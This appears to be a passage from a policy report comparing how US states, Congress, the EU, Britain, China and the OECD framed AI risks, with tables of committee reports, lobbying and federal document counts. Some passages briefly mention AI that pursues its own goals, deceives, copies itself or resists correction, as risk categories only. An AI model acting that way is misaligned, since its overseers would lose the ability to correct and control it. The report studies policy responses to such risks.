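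State legislatures and governors also set up committees to study AI. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found such committees in 31 states and read the reports that 18 of them had published. Fifteen committees listed responsible governance as a purpose, eleven listed economic growth, and ten listed better government services. Most described their aim as balancing benefits against risks.

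The committees' reports discussed the benefits of AI more than the risks. Researchers scored each of the 18 reports from 0 (no discussion) to 2 (substantial discussion), separately for benefits and risks, in nine areas. The highest possible total for benefits or risks in an area was therefore 36. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No committee mentioned any risk in agriculture.

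The researchers also recorded every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 research documents that classify AI risks:

| Risk | Committee reports | Research documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 61% | 63% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 50% | 17% |
| Lack of transparency | 50% | 33% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
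| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| Loss of human agency | 5% | 33% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 0% | 48% |

The article's text gives 13 per cent for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, but the table gives 16 per cent. The table's figure is more plausible because it matches three of the 18 reports, while no whole number of reports would give 13 per cent.

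Reviews of national strategies lacked this kind of count, and it fits the innovation-versus-rights framing closely. Nearly all the reports date from 2023 or later, so the release of ChatGPT did not by itself put loss of control on these committees' agendas. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the research documents exist to list AI risks, whereas several committees had to advise on a state government's own use of AI, where a biased benefits system is a more obvious problem than loss of control. Who sat on the committees and whom they invited may also have mattered. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from industry and three from civic groups.

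Legislatures could still address a risk two years after their state's official study had left it out. California and Illinois are both among the 18 states, and both later passed frontier laws. In California, the pressure for the law came from Senator Scott Wiener and outside safety groups.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress tried first to block state AI laws in general, and later proposals were more selective:

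| Date | Proposal | State laws at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban in a budget bill | Most AI regulation | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Ban in the annual defence bill | State AI laws generally | Republicans dropped it |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Laws that conflict with federal AI policy, with Colorado's as an example | Set up a task force to sue states |
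| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on AI development, for three years | Discussion draft |
| Summer 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" | Proposed for public comment |
| September 2026 | Senate draft | State AI laws | Under negotiation that month |

Lobbyists on both sides spent a total of $150 million, according to a *Forbes* figure cited in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The article names Americans for Responsible Innovation as a leading defender of state laws and reports that some of its donors had ties to effective altruism.

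The December 2025 order mainly threatened laws like Colorado's. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to explain when federal law overrides state rules that alter a model's truthful outputs. In 2026, the FTC proposed the view that a state that makes a company distort its model's answers is making it deceive customers. Federal law bans deceptive business practices, so under this view it overrides the state law where the two conflict.

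That argument is weak when applied to hiring. A bias check that changes a prediction that an applicant will perform badly does not falsify a fact, and it may make the prediction more accurate. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* adds that Colorado's original law never expressly required ideological bias. The privacy organisation EPIC objected in its *FTC AI Policy Statement Comment* (2026) that overriding state laws is a job for Congress, and that the proposal threatened companies for obeying those laws. By the time comments closed on 31 July, Colorado had repealed the law that the FTC used as its example.

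The House draft, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, instead proposed overriding state laws on how companies develop AI but not laws on how people use it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). New York City's hiring law would therefore probably have survived, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that three state laws on frontier AI might not. In exchange, the draft would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers and given CAISI a permanent legal basis.

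Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the bipartisan bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best federal attempt so far but wanted it to override fewer state laws and give the government stronger powers. In September, Senate negotiators went further on powers with a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. SB 1047's opponents had defeated a duty of care in California two years earlier, partly by arguing that the federal government should set such rules.

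Meanwhile, the FTC was using the same consumer protection law to investigate safety. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices without an AI law. If a company promises customers that it tests and contains its models, and an incident shows that it did neither, the promise may be deceptive. A developer that made no such promise would be harder to pursue on that ground. Consumer protection law also does not clearly cover a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own use.

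## Explanations compared across the cases

Officials in the nine cases set aside the extreme risks (loss of control and catastrophic misuse), mentioned them without requiring anything of developers, or left too few public documents to show what happened. No case contains proof that nobody raised these risks.

| Case | Dominant frame | Kind of absence | Who raised or opposed the extreme risks | What changed | Binding duty on developers |
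|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National strategies, 2017–2021 | Growth and leadership, with rights as a condition | Unclear for most countries, since no review counted mentions | Little evidence on either side | Newer strategies give AI safety more weight | None |
| Consultancy forecasts | Growth | Outside the economic models | No record | PwC's 2025 forecast made most of the gain depend on trust and cooperation | Not applicable |
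| United States, 2016–2022 | American leadership, then rights | Set aside in 2016 and in a 2020 draft memo | For: Bostrom, MIRI. Against: US Chamber of Commerce | The main emphasis moved to rights | None |
| EU expert group, 2018–2019 | Trustworthy AI as a competitive advantage | Cut to a paragraph and a footnote | For: Metzinger. Reportedly against: Dignum, Floridi | The explanations of long-term risks disappeared | None |
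| OECD Principles | Growth and human-centred values | Unclear for 2019 | No public record for 2019 | A 2024 clause on overriding AI systems | None in the Principles; South Korea's law since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Product safety, with rights and innovation | Missing from the 2021 proposal; early critics seldom named them | For rules on models: Future of Life Institute. Against: Google, Mistral, three governments | Duties for general-purpose models | Yes, enforceable since August 2026 |
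| United Kingdom | Growth and "pro-innovation" rules | Mentioned without a duty | For: Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Against the emphasis: campaigners on present harms | A testing institute | None by the end of 2025 |
| China | Party control of information, and growth | Mentioned in norms and guidance without a duty | For: Zeng Yi, a science ministry committee. Against: no record | Detailed technical guidance from 2024 | None specific to these risks |
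| United States, 2023–2026 | Security and rights, then leadership | Present in the 2023 order; loss of control missing from state committee reports | For: Amodei, safety groups. Against SB 1047: OpenAI, Google, Meta | Federal reporting ended and states passed laws | Federal reporting until January 2025; California's law since January 2026 |

### What each explanation predicts

Five explanations fit at least some of these cases:

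| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Framing | Governments that share a frame omit the same risks, and keep omitting them until the frame changes |
| Technology and evidence | Attention rises almost everywhere after the same technical advance, whatever the frame |
| Organised interests | Duties are missing or weak where the companies that would bear them lobby hardest |
| Available legal tools | The first laws cover harms that an existing law, office or test already handles |
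| Experts consulted | The list of risks changes with the people whom officials invite |

The explanations overlap. A ministry that sees AI as a source of growth will probably invite economists and company engineers, and a company may promote that framing because it wants lighter rules, so a single case can fit all five explanations. Comparing cases that are alike in most respects is more informative than examining one alone.

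Researchers also describe the framing itself differently. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as prominent in American AI policy. None of the three concerns losing control of the technology. *Setting the Agenda for AI*, a dissertation, found that federal documents gave ethics considerable attention, but often treated it superficially and as part of a concern with innovation and international competition. If so, the phrase "innovation versus rights" makes the two sides seem more evenly matched than they were in Washington.

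### Britain and the EU in 2021

In 2021, British and European officials had the same public evidence about AI. GPT-3 was a year old, and ChatGPT had not been released. Both governments wanted growth and discussed bias and privacy. Yet the British government took the risk of uncontrollable general AI seriously in its strategy, while the European Commission's proposed law had no separate rules for the models that might pose it.

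The kind of document explains more of this difference than the framing does. A strategy can easily mention any risk, but a draft law has to specify who must do what, and the Commission was using its powers over the single market to write rules for products. Advice may also have mattered, since a London think tank had asked the government three months earlier to include extreme risks in its strategy. A simple version of the framing explanation fails because British ministers were, if anything, keener on innovation than the Commission was. The state of the technology can't explain the difference either.

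The contrast explains only why one government mentioned the risk of losing control of AI systems. Neither government proposed requiring developers to prevent it. Both wanted growth and believed that systems posing this risk were distant, and either or both of these could plausibly explain the omission.

### Before and after ChatGPT

Between October 2023 and May 2024, the United States required reports on powerful models, Britain hosted its AI safety summit, Canada proposed duties for general-purpose systems, EU negotiators agreed on duties for such systems, a Chinese standards committee warned about AI that copies itself, and the OECD added a clause on overriding AI systems. These governments had different frames, legal systems and industries. The best evidence for the technology explanation in the nine cases is that so many governments acted within about seven months.

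However, they did not act independently. China and the EU both signed Britain's summit declaration, and the OECD cited the summit as a reason for its new clause. The EU's Council had also settled on some duties for general-purpose systems before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Nobody had lost control of ChatGPT, which mainly changed beliefs about how soon more capable systems might arrive.

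The framing explanation could still hold if the frame also changed, from innovation and rights to safety. It may have, but the argument is circular if the only evidence of the new frame is the new list of risks. The EU's stated aims for the AI Act were a single market and the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. These stayed much the same while the list grew, so a government can evidently add a risk without abandoning the old frame.

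New technology also did not have the same effect everywhere. The American state committees that reported after ChatGPT's release still did not mention AI pursuing its own goals. Attention to AI risks did not always lead to legal duties, either. Techdirt, citing Axios, reports that in 2026 the Trump administration presented a framework under which developers may voluntarily submit new models up to 30 days before release.

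How much evidence a government demands is partly a political choice. Casper and colleagues quote a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 on the grounds that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. They also quote Jacob Helberg, a technology policy adviser, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". The same demand for proof can therefore block laws on either catastrophic risks or discrimination. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose. Arguments about evidence are thus hard to separate from organised interests, though these affiliations don't make the call wrong.

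### What companies wanted and what they got

If lobbying had kept extreme risks off the agenda, attention to them should have fallen as lobbying grew. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and that industry hired 85 per cent of them. That year, the federal government first required developers to report on dangerous models. This timing fits poorly with the idea that lobbying kept these risks off the agenda, but it doesn't show that lobbying failed, since companies may have hired lobbyists because they saw rules coming.

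Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Both conditions are necessary, so a good law that companies helped to write isn't capture.

In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 experts in academia, civil society and government, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. They asked how industry influenced American policy:

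| Channel | Interviews that identified it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy aimed at policymakers | 13 |
| Influence through academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that officials receive | 9 |
| Industry's high status among officials | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, whereas in the classic theory large companies seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Most interviewees also did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They proposed 14 different goals for regulation, from preventing harm to competitiveness. This makes capture hard to identify, because people must first agree on what the public interest is.

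The interviewer showed participants a list of possible channels, which may have prompted some of their answers, and the counts reflect experts' opinions rather than how often each channel was used. Still, the prominence of agenda-setting matters here because, if companies promoted the idea that regulation threatens innovation, framing and organised interests would be parts of the same explanation.

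Safety can also supply arguments against regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies use protective technologies to influence the law. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the "nascency" of methods for evaluating AI "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the government in 2023 to concentrate on improving such methods. Google used privacy in a similar way, telling the European Commission that techniques for protecting personal data would make it difficult to give authorities direct access to datasets.

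Yew and Judge argue that this reasoning steers lawmakers towards voluntary standards that industry controls. They do not argue that the techniques are useless, and Amodei's point could be correct as well as convenient, since a law that requires an unreliable test may give false assurance. Companies' responses to modest laws can help distinguish a correct objection from a merely convenient one. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* notes that large parts of the industry fought SB 1047 although it covered only a narrow class of models. But the industry was not united, since Anthropic supported SB 53 a year later.

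The effect of lobbying is seldom clear, even when the lobbying is on public record. Tran and colleagues describe an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. In the nine cases, companies' influence is easiest to see in how weak a duty was and harder to see in the choice of risks, because companies fought rules on discrimination as well. In the EU's expert group, for instance, critics blamed industry for removing the red lines on surveillance and scoring, while academics led the dispute over general AI.

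### Whom officials asked

Membership also does not easily explain which risks the expert group listed, because the same group wrote both the draft and the final Guidelines. The consensus rule and a few members' strong opinions may explain the cut between the two versions. Similarly, staff of OpenAI and DeepMind helped prepare the OECD's 2019 Principles, which did not describe loss of control.

Still, an official who consulted widely and in good faith could easily have heard that existential risk from AI was a distraction. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports that the experts interviewed disliked the dominant stories about AI. One called superintelligence "a very easy thing to talk about", which doesn't make it the greatest risk. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee later concluded that fears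 for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, but that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

Expert advice is a plausible cause, but seldom an independent one. In Britain, the prime minister took an interest in advanced AI before the government appointed advisers who worried about it. To show that advisers changed policy, a researcher would need a case in which officials chose them for reasons other than an existing interest in the subject.

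### Legal tools and what governments cover now

Existing discrimination and data protection laws could have made new AI laws easier to write, by giving drafters definitions, regulators and court decisions to build on, but also less necessary. New York's hiring law is an example of the first effect. The second may explain why some European governments wrote little about rights in their AI strategies.

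Companies' documents followed a similar order. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents that leading American and Chinese developers published between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, while cyberattacks and weapons received more attention in the last two years. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that developers concentrate on harms that are already covered by law, easy to identify, and quick to make progress on. A company testing its chatbot isn't balancing innovation against rights as a legislator might, so this order can arise without that framing.

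*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, is the largest count of government documents. It examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including proposals that never became law. It distinguished a brief mention of a risk from "good coverage", which requires explicit measures, typically described in at least a paragraph.

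| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Good coverage | Good coverage as a share of mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 | 26% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 | 43% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 | 43% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 | 6% | 10 | 26% |

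Dangerous capabilities and weapons each appear in more documents than discrimination does, contrary to what one would expect from the innovation-versus-rights framing, at least for the period as a whole. Loss of control is still rare. The closest category is AI pursuing its own goals, though some documents about loss of control may also be counted under dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-copying.

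The legal tools explanation fits the difference in how early laws treated weapons and loss of control. Governments already had weapons laws, export controls and security agencies, but no office responsible for AI that resists correction. Federal documents that mention weapons or large cyberattacks are as likely to describe detailed measures as those that mention discrimination. The explanation fits privacy less well, since plenty of privacy law already existed but a low share of the coverage is detailed, perhaps because drafters relied on other statutes.

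These figures need caution for several reasons:

- A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents. The team had compared models with human reviewers on only six of them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that its method tends to find coverage that isn't there when a text contains general language about governance.
- Such errors matter most for rare subjects. If the model had wrongly found a risk in 2 per cent of the documents, that would be about 14 documents. They would make up 8 per cent of the mentions of privacy but 37 per cent of the mentions of AI pursuing its own goals.
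- The archive leaves out most general laws. Civil rights statutes therefore don't count unless somebody adapted them for AI, so the table understates legal protection against discrimination.
- A minor bill counts as much as a major executive order.
- An appendix attaches the description of weapons and cyberattacks to the category for fraud, and the reverse. This is probably a slip in the appendix. If the counts were swapped too, 160 documents would mention weapons and cyberattacks, 62 of them in detail.

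The totals also combine six years, so they can't show whether coverage changed after ChatGPT's release. They cover only one government, and the wider archive is mostly American as well.

*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* allows a small international comparison. Its researchers read eight government policies and 16 company policies line by line, without using language models for the coding, and sorted the risks into 314 detailed types and 45 broader categories. EU texts covered 23 of the broader categories, but the AI Act set mandatory requirements for only seven of them. Chinese rules also covered 23. The paper gives the number covered by President Biden's 2023 order as 20 in one place and 16 in another.

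All three governments covered discrimination, privacy violations and the unsafe autonomous operation of systems, among other categories. The last of these mostly concerns AI in settings such as critical infrastructure and is only loosely related to a model that resists correction. The study could not have measured loss of control well, because it left out the frameworks in which companies set limits for dangerous capabilities. It also predates the EU's code of practice. Its most useful result is the gap between 23 categories and seven, which shows that European lawmakers often named a risk without attaching a duty, even when the risk had nothing to do with advanced AI.

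Franklin (2026) found the same pattern in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, which scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies on 29 risks, based on one person's judgement. The documents ignored or merely acknowledged the risks in 88 per cent of the combinations of document and risk area. Alignment and control had the highest average score of the eight areas, at 1.04 out of 3, and economic risks had the lowest, at 0.30. This seems to contradict the federal figures, but Franklin chose documents partly for their relevance to the most advanced AI and included companies' own safety policies. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act.

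### Two experiments on framing

Document counts can't show that a frame caused anything. Experiments can, because researchers decide at random who sees which message.

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States, and they described the results in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others gave expert information, and a control message only introduced the think tank. Some messages were about economic and geopolitical competition, and others were about social and ethical effects.

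The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on the material, or registered for or attended the webinar. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent compared with the control message. If 100 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control message, about 130 would have responded to a story. Expert information worked as well as stories. Neither subject drew more engagement than the other among Republicans or Democrats.

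This result suggests that legislators in 2021 would listen to arguments about more than growth. But the experiment tested only the two sides of the innovation-versus-rights framing. No legislator received a story about a model that its developer could not shut down, so the results don't show whether legislators would have ignored one.

Hoes and Gilardi asked whether talk of extreme risks makes people care less about present ones. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely it was and how serious it would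 be.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment belief that AI could cause them rose by 0.18 points.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the 5 per cent level even if the headlines had no effect, so they corrected for this. After correction, the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

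Neither experiment shows what happens when people make law. Clicking a link takes a second, and an aide may have done it, whereas passing a bill requires a sponsor, committee time and a majority. A survey participant can rate every risk as serious, but a committee with time for three hearings has to choose, so it might neglect present harms even if none of its members had become less worried about them. Both studies also measured reactions to a single set of messages, while officials drafting the AI Act heard competing arguments for years.

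### Does talk of general AI crowd out present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, the advocacy organisation that published the criticism of the EU's expert group, made the institutional version of the distraction argument in September 2025. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks deserve attention but object to centring policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

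Loi and colleagues first object that people who treat AGI as inevitable stop asking which AI systems a society wants, and ask only how to make the coming ones safe. They also distrust calculations that multiply the chance of catastrophe by the number of people affected. Experts' estimates of that chance are personal judgements, unlike the measured frequency of heads in coin tosses, and even a 1 per cent chance multiplied by a nearly endless number of future people outweighs any violation of rights today. They add that violations of rights can weaken democracies until they cannot cooperate against a catastrophe, but that this route to disaster gets less attention because it is harder to model.

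Like Corporate Europe Observatory, they argue that distant risks suit technology companies. Their reason is that preparing for such risks doesn't threaten current profits. As evidence of influence, they cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research and a fellow it placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI.

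The best reply is the principle Metzinger endorsed, that expensive precautions against improbable disasters can be worthwhile. It applies even if only people alive today count. The probability is still a judgement, as is the decision to ignore it. Casper and colleagues' argument about harms without precedent applies here, because nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

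The claim about profits may hold for research grants, but it is hard to reconcile with companies' resistance to binding duties in the AI Act and SB 1047.

The claim that talk of extreme risk diverts attention from present harms requires several steps, as *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out. Even if investment in AI rose while people were discussing extinction, someone would still have to show that the discussion caused the investment and that the investment reduced work on present harms. A simpler possibility is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm.

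This reply is weaker against the concern about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The drafters of the EU's code of practice did move discrimination off the main list of risks while keeping loss of control on it, and Britain's AI institute narrowed its work to security.

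The AI Act's definition of systemic risk may explain the European change, and ministers' emphasis on national security may explain the British one. In the United States, the strongest opposition to discrimination rules came from businesses and an administration hostile to diversity policies. If a regulator moved staff or money from discrimination cases to advanced models and gave extreme risks as its reason, that would be evidence of real displacement.
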